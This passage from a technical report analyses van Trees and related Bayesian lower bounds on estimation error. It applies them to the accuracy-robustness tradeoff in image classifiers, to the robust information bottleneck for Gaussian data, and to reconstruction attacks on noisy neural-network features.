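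They then measured the gaps in four image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small images in ten categories), SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of the ImageNet categories). They used the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Robustness to perturbations of size ε requires a gap of more than 2ε.

| Images | Usual ε | Distance required (2ε) | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
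|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For SVHN, they first removed three of 73,257 examples: two copies of an image with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two other very noisy images. From these distances and their theorem, Yang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff in image classification is not intrinsic. They pointed out that the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap, since its Gaussian coordinates have unlimited range and its reliable coordinate sometimes disagrees with the label.

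The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weak evidence for its premise. Suppose someone drew 50,000 points from the Tsipras distribution with 10,000 Gaussian coordinates. All pairs from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, because each pair has 10,000 chances to differ widely in some coordinate. The attack in that example has ε = 0.06, so the sample would easily pass the distance test, even though the classes overlap and every accurate classifier is provably fragile. Yang and colleagues say that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution unless the samples represent its full range.

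Their experiments suggest that poor generalization is the practical obstacle. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images, compared with 93.8% of test images for an ordinary network. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, helped somewhat. For one robust training method on SVHN, it raised test accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalize well. The gap in Bunzel's 2026 comparison shows that the practical problem persists beyond the early methods, but it doesn't show whether the limit comes from the data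 or from training.

Classes that overlap slightly also have a small average slope. In the Tsipras distribution, let x be the sum of the 10,000 Gaussian coordinates divided by 100, which has variance 1 and mean 3 or −3, depending on the label. The probability of the positive label given x is 1/(1 + exp(−6x)), whose average slope is about 0.006, so the van Trees bound on the lost accuracy is at most 0.00004. A binary feature that equals +1 with this probability has a sensitivity of 0.037 and matches the label 99.8% of the time. The van Trees inequality therefore cannot reproduce the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. Their attack moves the input by a Euclidean distance of 6, while Φ(T|X) measures the response to very small changes.

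### Targets that rise and fall

The bound can also be zero when the error is large, because positive and negative slopes can cancel. Let Y = X², where X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The slope 2x is negative for x < 0 and positive for x > 0, so it averages to zero and the bound is zero. But a feature that is pure noise has an error of 2, the full variance of X². The same cancellation affects a medical label that means "too low or too high", or any class that fills a ball in the middle of a symmetric distribution.

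The remedy is to weight different inputs differently before averaging. Choose a function v(x) and, in the van Trees proof, replace U with the derivative of v(x)·p(x, t) in x, divided by p(x, t). Integration by parts now gives E[v(X)·m′(X)] instead of E[m′(X)]. Let φ(x) be the sensitivity of the feature at input x, so that Φ(T|X) is the average of φ(X). Then

mmse(m(X)|T) ≥ (E[v·m′])²/(E[v²·φ] + K(v))

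where K(v) = E[(v′ + v·(log p)′)²] and every function is evaluated at X. With v = 1, K(v) is J(X) and the original inequality returns. Gill and Levit prove a general version with freely chosen weight matrices, and Tsang (2020), in *Physics-inspired forms of the Bayesian Cramér-Rao bound*, writes the case of a single target with a vector of weights, one for each coordinate.

For Y = X², take v(x) = x, which is negative where the slope is negative. The numerator becomes (E[2X²])² = 4. With T = aX + Z, the term E[v²·φ] is a², and K(v) = E[(1 − X²)²] = 2. The bound is therefore 4/(2 + a²), while the exact error is 4/(1 + a²) − 2/(1 + a²)².

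| a | Unweighted bound | Weighted bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Every weight that meets the smoothness and boundary conditions gives a valid bound, so a bad choice only makes the bound loose. In one dimension, one of Gill and Levit's choices reduces to v = m′/φ, the slope of the target divided by the sensitivity of the feature. For Y = X², this is proportional to x, the weight used above. When the feature is very informative, K(v) becomes negligible and the bound approaches E[m′(X)²/φ(X)]. This limit is the average over inputs of the Cramér-Rao floor times the squared slope of the target, so rises and falls in the target no longer cancel.

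Weights also help when the feature is more sensitive to some inputs than to others. *Integrated Communication and Bayesian Estimation of Fixed Channel States* (2025) notes that, even with abundant data, estimators can attain the unweighted bound only if the Fisher information is the same for every value of the unknown quantity. In *Weighted Bayesian Cramér–Rao Bound for Mixed-Resolution Parameter Estimation*, Mazor and Routtenberg (2025) study receivers that combine precise readings with readings that record only a sign. When the signal is much stronger than the noise, the sign is always the same and carries no information, so a stronger signal can make the error larger. The unweighted bound does not show this increase. In their simulations with a single unknown number, weighting by the inverse of the information gave a tighter bound, close to the one with the best possible weight.

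A weight v(x) can also handle densities with hard edges, because only the product v(x)·p(x) has to vanish at an edge, as Tsang states. For X uniform on [0, 1], the ordinary bound on mmse(X|T) is zero. With v(x) = x(1 − x) and T = aX + Z, the weighted bound is 1/(12 + 1.2a²), which at a = 0 equals 1/12, the exact variance of X.

Weighting improves the bound for the threshold label just as much. The label is in doubt only for inputs near zero, so the weight should be concentrated within about 1/a of zero. Taking v(x) = exp(−a|x|) gives bounds of 0.158, 0.065 and 0.020 for a = 1, 3 and 10, compared with 0.167, 0.072 and 0.022 for the true mmse(Y|T). The unweighted bound fell too fast as a grew because it averaged the information over all inputs, including the many whose labels were not in doubt.

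Bacharach, Fritsche and colleagues (2019) gave the general principle behind such bounds in *Some Results on Tighter Bayesian Lower Bounds on the Mean-Square Error*. If a function W(X, T) averages to zero for each value of T, then mmse(m(X)|T) is at least (E[m(X)·W])²/E[W²], with equality when W is proportional to the error m(X) − E[m(X)|T]. The weighted scores are one family of such functions, and a good weight makes the score resemble the error. If there is a gap between the classes, no weight v gives a positive bound, because m′ is zero wherever there are inputs.

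## Gaussian data: the case in which the bound is attained

The bounds so far take the feature as given. Someone designing a feature will want to know the smallest error that any feature can achieve for a given sensitivity. When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the van Trees inequality gives this minimum exactly.

### The robust information bottleneck

Pensia and colleagues choose the feature T to minimise

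mmse(Y|T) + β·Φ(T|X)

over all conditional densities p(t|x). If Y has several coordinates, mmse(Y|T) is the sum of their squared errors. In a second version, −I(T;Y) replaces the squared error, which suits targets that are categories.

The number β is the weight given to sensitivity relative to mean squared error. With β = 0.25, one more unit of sensitivity is worthwhile only if it lowers the mean squared error by more than 0.25. When β is zero, the best choice is to pass on the whole input. When β is large enough, the best feature in the Gaussian case is pure noise, which is perfectly robust but useless for prediction.

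Rescaling T changes neither term. The squared error stays the same because anyone with the rescaled feature can undo the rescaling. The sensitivity stays the same because rescaling only divides the density of T given x by a factor that does not depend on x. A designer can therefore fix the noise variance at 1 without losing anything.

Rescaling X changes Φ(T|X), as in the earlier example of millimetres and centimetres. If the input is squeezed along one direction, reading that direction requires more sensitivity, and the best feature changes. The original information bottleneck uses only mutual information, which the squeeze doesn't change, so its best feature stays the same.

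Pensia and colleagues show the difference with two classes in the plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each class the first coordinate has variance 2 and the second has variance 0.2. The feature is T = w·X + Z, with Z standard Gaussian noise, so its sensitivity Φ(T|X) is ‖w‖². With no limit on sensitivity, the best w gives most weight to the less noisy second coordinate, at an angle of about 84° to the first axis. When the sensitivity is 1 the best angle is about 68°, and it approaches 45° as the sensitivity goes to zero. Under the original information bottleneck, the angle does not depend on the limit on I(T;X).

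### The best features for Gaussian data

Let the input X and the target Y be jointly Gaussian, and let the coordinates of X be independent, each with variance σ². Let Σxy be the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of X and those of Y, and let Σyx be its transpose. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the nonzero eigenvalues of ΣxyΣyx, and let u₁, u₂, … be the matching perpendicular eigenvectors in the input space. When σ = 1, direction uᵢ accounts for λᵢ of the target's variance.

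Pensia and colleagues prove that an optimal feature has one coordinate for each of these directions,

Tᵢ = √dᵢ·(uᵢ·X)/σ + Zᵢ

where the Zᵢ are independent standard Gaussian noise and the strengths are

dᵢ = √(λᵢ/β) − 1 if λᵢ ≥ β, and dᵢ = 0 otherwise.

The formula follows from minimizing the error plus β times the sensitivity in each direction. With σ = 1, a direction with strength d adds d to the sensitivity and leaves an error of λ/(1 + d). Increasing d reduces this error at the rate λ/(1 + d)², so the sum keeps falling until that rate drops to β, at d = √(λ/β) − 1. If λ is below β, the rate is already less than β at d = 0, and the best feature drops the direction.

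For example, let X have two independent coordinates of variance 1, and let the targets be Y₁ = 2X₁ + noise and Y₂ = X₂ + noise. Then λ = (4, 1). The excess error is mmse(Y|T) − mmse(Y|X), the part of the error that comes from using T instead of X.

| Price β | Strength d₁ | Strength d₂ | Sensitivity | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 |
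| 0.04 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 19 | 9 | 28 | 0.3 |

At β = 1, the feature does not depend on X₂. The excess error is 3, of which 4/2 = 2 comes from the first target and 1, the full variance, from the second. At β = 0.25, the excess error is 4/4 + 1/2 = 1.5. As β grows, the weaker direction disappears at β = 1 and the stronger one at β = 4.

Eliminating β gives the smallest excess error for each level of sensitivity Φ, which is the frontier between accuracy and sensitivity:

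excess error = 1 + 4/(1 + Φ) for Φ ≤ 1

excess error = 9/(2 + Φ) for Φ ≥ 1

The two pieces meet smoothly at Φ = 1, and the slope of the frontier at any point is −β. The curve is steep at first, so raising the sensitivity from 0 to 1 removes 2 of the 5 units of excess error, while raising it from 13 to 28 removes only 0.3. At large sensitivities, halving the sensitivity roughly doubles the excess error. The excess error is positive at every finite sensitivity, unlike in the earlier case of two classes with a gap between them, where a feature of zero sensitivity could predict the label perfectly.

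### How the mutual-information version differs

The noise in the targets does not affect the table above, because no feature can remove it. It does matter when the objective uses I(T;Y), because a feature can carry only a little information about a very noisy target. Suppose the noise in Y₁ has variance 16 and the noise in Y₂ has variance 0.25. The squared correlation between each target and its input coordinate is then 4/20 = 0.2 for Y₁ and 1/1.25 = 0.8 for Y₂.

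With σ = 1, the first small amount of sensitivity given to a coordinate yields information at a rate of half the squared correlation. The best feature therefore drops X₁ at β = 0.1 and X₂ at β = 0.4. The squared-error version drops X₂ first, because less of the total squared error depends on it. The choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. The squared-error version suits someone who has to predict both targets in millimetres, while the information version suits someone who cares how well the feature distinguishes the possible values of each target.

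For Gaussian data, the original information bottleneck has a solution of the same general form. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, describe it as a noisy linear projection that gains directions one at a time, at critical values of the trade-off parameter. If the objective is to minimise I(T;X) − γ·I(T;Y), a direction enters when γ exceeds one over its squared correlation, so X₂ enters at γ = 1.25 and X₁ at γ = 5. These critical values depend only on correlations, so they do not change with the units. In the robust version with σ² ≠ 1, the critical values of β are proportional to σ², because a fixed perturbation matters less when the inputs are more spread out.

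### Why no other feature does better

The formula for dᵢ gives the best feature among those that are linear in X with added Gaussian noise. We need a separate argument to show that no other feature, such as a nonlinear one or one with non-Gaussian noise, does better. The matrix van Trees inequality gives a short argument, which is new to this report.

For jointly Gaussian data with mean zero, the regression function is linear: m(x) = Cx, where C = ΣyxΣx⁻¹ and Σx is the covariance matrix of X. Its slopes are the same at every input, so nothing cancels when one averages them. For several targets at once, the inequality for functions of the input gives

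mmse(Y|T) − mmse(Y|X) ≥ tr[C(F + J)⁻¹Cᵀ]

where F is the average Fisher matrix of the feature and J = Σx⁻¹ is that of the prior. Take σ = 1, so that J is the identity and CᵀC has the eigenvalues λᵢ.

Now fix the sensitivity at Φ. Whatever the feature is, its matrix F has no negative eigenvalues and its trace is Φ. The smallest value of the right-hand side over all such matrices is therefore a lower bound for every feature with sensitivity Φ. If F has eigenvalues f₁, f₂, …, a standard inequality for traces shows that the right-hand side is smallest when F has the same eigenvectors as CᵀC and its largest eigenvalue goes with the largest λ. It then equals

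λ₁/(1 + f₁) + λ₂/(1 + f₂) + …

Minimising this sum over fᵢ that add up to Φ is the same allocation problem as before. The solution is fᵢ = dᵢ, so the lower bound coincides with the frontier. The linear feature attains the bound because, given T, the input is Gaussian with covariance exactly (F + J)⁻¹.

In the example, every feature with sensitivity 4 has an excess error of at least 1.5. This includes neural networks of any size with any kind of noise, if the feature meets the conditions of the van Trees inequality. Features with uniform noise do not meet them, and the formula for Φ(T|X) can wrongly give zero for these features.

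Pensia and colleagues give a longer proof. They treat a feature as a split of the distribution of X into conditional distributions, one for each value of T, and look for the split with the best average score. They first prove that the best score for a pair of inputs is at most the sum of the best scores for each alone, a property called subadditivity. Then they take two independent copies of an optimal solution and form the sum and difference of the two inputs, each divided by √2. This rotation leaves the total score unchanged, so by subadditivity the sum and difference must be independent given the features. Independent copies have an independent sum and difference only if they are Gaussian. The technique comes from Geng and Nair's work on communication channels.

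The mutual-information version seems to need this machinery. Its score for a conditional distribution is −H(Y) − βJ(X), where H is entropy. Among distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the lowest Fisher information, which raises the score, but also the highest entropy, which lowers it. In the squared-error version, the error depends only on the covariance, so the Gaussian has no such disadvantage and the van Trees inequality is enough.

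For squared error, the paper only sketches the proof and refers to the steps of the other version. The sketch mistakenly writes mmse(Y|T) as the trace of Cov(Y) − Cov(Y|T), which is the variance that T explains, not the error that remains. This doesn't affect the formula for dᵢ, because its derivation starts from the correct expression. The short argument above also confirms the result.

### When the input covariance is not a multiple of the identity

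Pixels in a scan have different variances and are correlated with their neighbours, so assuming Σx = σ²I is unrealistic even if everything is Gaussian. The short argument extends to any invertible Σx. A linear feature with Gaussian noise still attains the matrix bound, so the frontier is the minimum of tr[C(F + Σx⁻¹)⁻¹Cᵀ] over matrices F with no negative eigenvalues and trace Φ. This problem is convex, and standard software can solve it numerically for inputs of moderate size.

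A formula is missing in the general case. In their 2019 preprint, Pensia and colleagues replaced the sensitivity penalty with a larger quantity that is easier to minimise. When Σx = σ²I, this quantity equals the penalty only for a one-dimensional input, although they stated that it always does. With p coordinates it is p times the penalty, or 784 times for a 28 × 28 image. They left the replacement out of the revised version.

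A single target does allow a formula, also derived here. Let m(x) = b·x, where b is the vector of slopes. For any vector v, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

bᵀ(F + Σx⁻¹)⁻¹b ≥ (b·v)²/(vᵀFv + vᵀΣx⁻¹v)

Since vᵀFv is at most Φ‖v‖², choosing v = (Σx⁻¹ + ΦI)⁻¹b yields

excess error ≥ bᵀ(Σx⁻¹ + ΦI)⁻¹b

The feature T = √Φ·(v·X)/‖v‖ + Z, a single projection plus standard Gaussian noise, attains this bound. The best direction v depends on the sensitivity Φ. When Φ is large, v points along b, the direction in which the expected target changes fastest. When Φ is small, v points along Σx·b, which gives more weight to directions in which the inputs vary a lot.

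Suppose X₁ has standard deviation 1, X₂ is independent of X₁ with standard deviation 0.1, and Y = X₁ + 10X₂ + noise. Each coordinate contributes a variance of 1 to Y. The last column of the table is for a feature that always projects onto b = (1, 10).

| Sensitivity | Weight on X₂ relative to X₁ | Smallest excess error | Excess error when projecting on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.96 |
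| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.092 | 0.096 |

At low sensitivity, the best feature barely depends on X₂, although X₂ matters as much to the target as X₁. A feature that captures X₂ accurately must react to changes of less than 0.1, which makes it very sensitive.

This example conflicts with the formula published by Pensia and colleagues for the best feature in the mutual-information version with a general Σx and small enough β. For a single target, their formula always projects on b. But when the target is Gaussian and the feature is linear with Gaussian noise, I(T;Y) rises exactly when mmse(Y|T) falls, so the feature with the smaller error in the table is also better by their objective. It remains better at every finite sensitivity, and a very small β only narrows the gap.

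The problem appears to lie in one step of their proof. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero requires a matrix whose rank is at most the number of targets to equal a multiple of Σx⁻¹, which has full rank. This is impossible when there are fewer targets than input coordinates. The proof multiplies both sides by further matrices and solves the resulting smaller equation, but a solution of that equation need not solve the original. The result for Σx = σ²I does not depend on this step.

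## Where the bound is loose, in theory and in measurement

The van Trees inequality gives the exact frontier between accuracy and sensitivity for Gaussian data, but for most other data its bound is below the smallest achievable error, sometimes far below. Part of the gap comes from the shape of the input's distribution, and part from averaging the feature's information over directions and inputs.

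### Inputs with exact values, edges or gaps

An input on [−1, 1] with density cos²(πx/2), a smooth hump that falls to zero at both ends, has prior information J(X) = π². Without any feature, the van Trees bound is therefore 1/π² ≈ 0.101, compared with a true variance of 0.131. An input that equals −1 or 1 with equal probability has infinite J(X), so the bound is zero although the variance is 1. Adding the feature T = X + Z, with Z standard Gaussian, reduces the true error to 0.45, but the bound is still zero.

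Real data often resemble the ±1 input. Text consists of separate words, most pixels in a scanned digit are close to pure black or pure white, and photographs fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs makes J(X) finite, but the bound then applies to the noisy input. Suppose a pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and the added noise has standard deviation s. With s = 0.25, J(X) is 11.6 and the bound without a feature is 0.086, while the noisy pixel's variance is 0.31. With s = 0.01, J(X) is 10,000 and the bound is 0.0001, while the variance is 0.25. The bound of 0.0001 is the variance of the added noise, and it leaves out the much larger error from not knowing whether the pixel was black or white.

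A weight function fixes the problem caused by a hard edge in the input distribution, as it did for the uniform input on [0, 1], but not the problem caused by a gap. Let X be uniform on the two intervals [0, 1/2] and [1, 3/2], so that its variance is 13/48, or 0.271. Any weighted score that meets the boundary conditions averages to zero within each interval, so it can reflect only the uncertainty about where X lies inside its interval. Without a feature, no weight gives a bound above 1/48 = 0.021, the variance within one interval. Most of the error comes from not knowing which interval X is in, and no bound built from derivatives includes that part.

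### Uneven information

The trace form of the bound is loose when the feature is informative about some directions and not others. In the earlier example of a feature that measures only one of two coordinates, the trace bound was 0.04 and the true error was 1.01.

The same problem arises when some input coordinates vary much more than others, as they do in images. Suppose an input has 784 independent Gaussian coordinates, 20 with standard deviation 1 and 764 with standard deviation 0.01. If the feature is pure noise, the true error is the total variance, 20.08. The matrix bound equals this, but the trace bound is only 0.08. The 764 narrow coordinates contribute almost nothing to the error but nearly all of J(X). The trace form averages their information over all 784 coordinates, including the 20 wide ones.

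*A Comprehensive Study on Ziv-Zakai Lower Bounds on the MMSE* (Jeong, Dytso and Cardone, 2024) criticises the van Trees bound because it does not in general add up over independent coordinates, as the true error does. The trace form has this defect, but the matrix form does add up when each coordinate has its own independent observation, because F and J are then diagonal. The matrix form takes more computation, however. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 coordinates, so F + J has more than 22 billion entries.

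Averaging over inputs also loosens the bound. Suppose the sensitivity φ(x) is 1 for half the inputs and 99 for the other half, and an estimator sees n independent copies of the feature. For large n, the best error is close to the average of 1/(n·φ(x)), which is 0.505/n. The van Trees bound uses the average sensitivity, 50, so it approaches 0.02/n and stays too low by a factor of about 25 however large n becomes. *Integrated Communication and Bayesian Estimation of Fixed Channel States* cites a variant of the bound, derived by Aharon and Tabrikian, that is exact in the limit of abundant data.

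### Gaussian noise and Stam's inequality

For additive Gaussian noise one can write down the gap exactly. Let T = X + σZ, and let J(T) be the Fisher information of the density of T itself. Differentiating the density p(t) under the integral over x gives a formula for the best estimate:

E[X|T] = T + σ²·(log p)′(T)

The noise T − X is the sum of T − E[X|T], which equals −σ²·(log p)′(T), and the estimation error E[X|T] − X. These two parts are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to σ². Hence

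mmse(X|T) = σ² − σ⁴·J(T)

Stam's inequality, from 1959, limits J(T). For independent variables A and B it states that

1/J(A + B) ≥ 1/J(A) + 1/J(B)

with equality only when both are Gaussian. Setting A = X and B = σZ gives J(T) ≤ J(X)/(1 + σ²J(X)), and substituting this into the formula for the error gives

mmse(X|T) ≥ 1/(1/σ² + J(X))

This is the van Trees bound, since the sensitivity of T is 1/σ². So with Gaussian noise, the bound is exact only for Gaussian X. An earlier example attained the bound with a two-humped input, but this is not a contradiction because the feature in that example was binary.

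The black-or-white pixel with s = 0.25 shows how large the gap can be. Centred at zero and measured in units of s, it is the same two-humped input, an equal mixture of Gaussians with variance 1 and means 2 and −2. The feature is now T = aX + Z, which corresponds to σ = 1/a.

| a | Sensitivity | van Trees bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.38 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
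| 3 | 9 | 0.103 | 0.104 |

At a = 3, the feature almost always reveals which hump X came from, so X given T is nearly Gaussian. At small a, the hump remains uncertain and the bound is too low by a factor of two to four. For this input, the bound is therefore loosest for the most robust features and understates how much accuracy they lose.

### Bounds that compare distant inputs

Derivatives describe what happens when the input moves by a tiny amount. Several older bounds use finite jumps instead. John Hammersley published the simplest in 1950, and Douglas Chapman and Herbert Robbins found it independently in 1951. For an unbiased estimator g(T) of a number x, and any jump δ,

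Var(g(T)) ≥ δ² / E[(p(T|x + δ)/p(T|x) − 1)²]

The proof is the Cramér-Rao proof with a finite difference in place of the derivative. When the input changes by δ, the average of an unbiased estimator must also change by δ, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits how small the estimator's variance can be. The user may pick the δ that gives the tightest bound. As δ shrinks to zero, the bound becomes the Cramér-Rao bound, so the best choice of δ gives a bound at least as tight as Cramér-Rao.

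When T = f(x) + σZ, the denominator is exp(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²/σ²) − 1, so the bound is large if two distant inputs have nearly the same feature. A jump δ doesn't improve on the Cramér-Rao bound when f is linear, but the improvement can be very large when f returns close to an earlier value. Take f(x) = 0.1x + sin(2πx) with σ = 0.1. The slope at x = 0 is steep, so the Cramér-Rao bound there is only 0.00025. But f(1) exceeds f(0) by only 0.1, one standard deviation of the noise, so a jump of δ = 1 gives a bound of 1/(e − 1) = 0.58.

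Like the Cramér-Rao bound, the Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bound covers only unbiased estimators. Its Bayesian counterpart, the Bobrovsky-Zakai bound, uses the ratio of joint densities p(x + δ, t)/p(x, t), and it runs into trouble at hard edges. The Weiss-Weinstein bound avoids this by taking roots. In its most common form it uses

W = √(p(X + δ, T)/p(X, T)) − √(p(X − δ, T)/p(X, T))

Shifting the integration variable by δ shows that W averages to zero for every value of T. The general principle of Bacharach and colleagues then gives mmse(X|T) ≥ (E[X·W])²/E[W²]. In *A class of Weiss-Weinstein bounds and its relationship with the Bobrovsky-Mayer-Wolf-Zakai bounds*, Chaumette, Renaux and El Korso (2016) construct a family of such bounds that place essentially no conditions on where the densities are positive. As the jumps shrink, the family becomes a generalized van Trees bound.

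Jacob Ziv and Moshe Zakai started from a different idea in 1969. Anyone with a good estimate of X can also decide whether the input was x or x + t, by picking the closer of the two. The decision can be wrong only if the estimate misses by at least t/2. Let Pₑ(x, x + t) be the smallest error probability of any such decision, with the two inputs weighted by their densities. Then the probability of a miss of t/2 or more is at least

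h(t) = ∫ (p(x) + p(x + t))·Pₑ(x, x + t) dx

The mean squared error is the integral over t of t/2 times the probability of such a miss, so

mmse(X|T) ≥ ∫ (t/2)·h(t) dt

The probability of missing by at least a given amount never rises as that amount grows, so one may first replace h(t) with its highest value at t or any larger separation. Engineers call this step valley filling. The simpler single-point bound uses only one separation and equals the largest value of t²·h(t)/2.

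Jeong and colleagues removed the requirement that X have a density, so these bounds now also apply to discrete inputs. The table compares the bounds when the feature is pure noise and the true error is the variance. The Ziv-Zakai column includes valley filling.

| Input | Variance | van Trees | Weiss-Weinstein | Ziv-Zakai | Single-point Ziv-Zakai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density cos²(πx/2) on [−1, 1] | 0.131 | 0.101 | 0.121 | 0.131 | 0.096 |
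| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.083 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.083 | 0.074 |
| Uniform on [0, 1/2] and [1, 3/2] | 0.271 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.201 | 0.250 |
| −1 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

For a continuous one-dimensional input, Jeong and colleagues prove that the Ziv-Zakai bound without valley filling is exact if and only if the density of X given each value of T is symmetric with a single peak. The van Trees bound is exact only if that density is Gaussian with the same variance for every T, a much stronger condition. For inputs that cluster in a few places, the single-point version of the Ziv-Zakai bound tends to be tighter. Jeong and colleagues also tested mixtures of two Gaussians with a feature of pure noise, and the full Ziv-Zakai bound was tighter than the van Trees bound in every mixture they tried.

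The ranking also depends on how informative the feature is. For X = ±1 and T = aX + Z, the Weiss-Weinstein bound is exp(−a²), and the single-point Ziv-Zakai bound is twice the probability that Z exceeds a.

| a | van Trees | Weiss-Weinstein | Single-point Ziv-Zakai | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.046 | 0.069 |

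Results for very informative features differ between fields. *Non-asymptotic quantum metrology* (2019) reports that in quantum estimation the Weiss-Weinstein bound becomes exact as the number of measurements grows, whereas the Ziv-Zakai bound matches the right rate but is not exact in general. For additive Gaussian noise, Jeong and colleagues prove that the full Ziv-Zakai bound becomes exact as the noise shrinks, even for inputs that are partly discrete. Suppose a pixel is exactly black with probability 0.8 and varies continuously otherwise. When the noise variance η is small, the true error and the Ziv-Zakai bound are both close to 0.2η, while the van Trees bound is zero.

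These alternative bounds are better for evaluating a given feature, but they do not give a better bound on the trade-off between accuracy and sensitivity. They depend on how well T distinguishes inputs that lie far apart, which Φ(T|X) does not determine. For two well-separated classes, the feature T = Y has zero average sensitivity and distinguishes the classes perfectly. Any bound stated in terms of Φ(T|X) must allow for such features, so it cannot gain the extra tightness of the Ziv-Zakai bound without a further assumption.

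### Estimating the bound from samples

Nobody has a formula for the density of photographs, so J(X) has to come from data. The standard method is score matching, which fits a function s(x) to the unknown score ∇ log p(x). The obvious objective, E‖s(X) − ∇ log p(X)‖², contains the unknown score, but integration by parts turns it into

E‖s(X)‖² + 2·E[div s(X)] + a constant

where div s is the sum of the derivatives of each entry of s in its own coordinate. Samples of X are enough to estimate the first two terms. The estimate of J(X) is then the average of ‖s(X)‖².

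An imperfect fit biases this estimate in an unfortunate direction. Suppose the family of candidate functions includes every multiple of each member, as it does for a neural network with a linear last layer. At the best fit in the family,

E‖s(X)‖² = J(X) − E‖s(X) − ∇ log p(X)‖²

The estimate of J(X) is therefore too low by exactly the fitting error, which makes the computed lower bound too high. The bound may then exceed the true error, in which case it is false. Finite-sample errors are additional and can raise or lower the computed bound.

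Score matching can also supply the feature's part of the bound. Habi, Messer and Bresler (2025), in *Learned Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bound for Unknown Measurement Models Using Score Neural Networks*, learn the whole bound from pairs of inputs and observations when neither distribution is known. One of their methods fits the score of X given T directly, while the other fits the prior's score first, then uses it to fit the feature's score. The second method lets the designer build known physics into the network, and one fitted model gives the bound for any number of repeated observations. Their applications include estimating a frequency in recorded underwater noise.

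Habi and colleagues prove that the learned bound converges to the van Trees bound as the sample grows, provided that the network can represent the true scores and training finds the best fit. Better learning therefore removes the estimation error but does not tighten the inequality itself. The convergence may also be slow. Their guarantee that the estimated matrix is invertible requires a sample size proportional to the square of the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of F + J to the smallest. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 and a feature of pure noise, this ratio is 10,000 and its square is 100 million. The condition is only sufficient, so fewer samples may be enough, but it suggests that the bound is hard to learn for images with very little added noise.

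### Reconstruction attacks on noisy features

Research on private data encoding has tested the inequality on neural networks. A user's device runs the first layers of a network, adds noise to the resulting feature and sends it to a server, which finishes the computation. The designer wants a guarantee that nobody with access to the feature can reconstruct the input. *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten, 2021) introduced Fisher information as a measure of such leakage and calculated Cramér-Rao bounds for generalized linear models, where this is easy. Maeng and colleagues extended the approach to encoders and used the van Trees inequality to cover biased attacks.

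An attack's error is only an upper limit on the minimum error, because a better attack may exist:

lower bound ≤ mmse(X|T) ≤ error of any attack

A small gap between the two ends shows that the bound is tight, but a large gap could result from a loose bound or a weak attack, and the experiment alone is not enough to determine which.

The artificial Gaussian test described earlier avoids this ambiguity because its true error has a formula. If the entries of the encoder's random matrix are independent with equal variance, the information is spread almost evenly over the 784 directions, and the true error is only about 8.5% above the trace bound even when the noise is very small. The close match in that test was therefore expected, and it is a poor guide to how tight the bound is for networks and images with uneven information.

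For real images, Maeng and colleagues used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with an encoder that applied a convolution and added Gaussian noise. They estimated the prior information by sliced score matching, which checks the fit along random directions and takes less computation than ordinary score matching. The method was unreliable on raw images, so they first added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every image. One attack, which is unbiased for this encoder, searched for the image whose noiseless feature best matched the observed one. The other was a neural network trained to reconstruct images from features.

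With this much noise in the images, the estimated van Trees bound stayed below the error of both attacks on both data sets. The trained network's error fell below the Cramér-Rao bound when the feature carried little information, which is possible for a biased attack. Maeng and colleagues plot the comparison but give no numerical gap. The added noise also makes the test easy. Stam's inequality implies that J(X) per pixel is at most 1/0.25² = 16, so without a feature the noise alone keeps the exact bound at or above 0.0625 per pixel, whatever the photographs look like.

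With a noise level of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the estimated bound failed at an average information of about 1,000 per pixel, where an attack had a smaller error than the bound allowed. At about 0.01 per pixel, the bound was looser than before. The inequality holds if the inputs meet its conditions, so the failure probably comes from the estimate of J(X). Maeng and colleagues suspect that score matching breaks down when images lie close to a thin surface and the density changes rapidly at its edge. This is consistent with the bias derived above, since a poor fit gives too low a value for J(X). Even an exact J(X) would not fix the method, because it could be as high as 10,000 per pixel, which would reduce the bound to about 0.0001.

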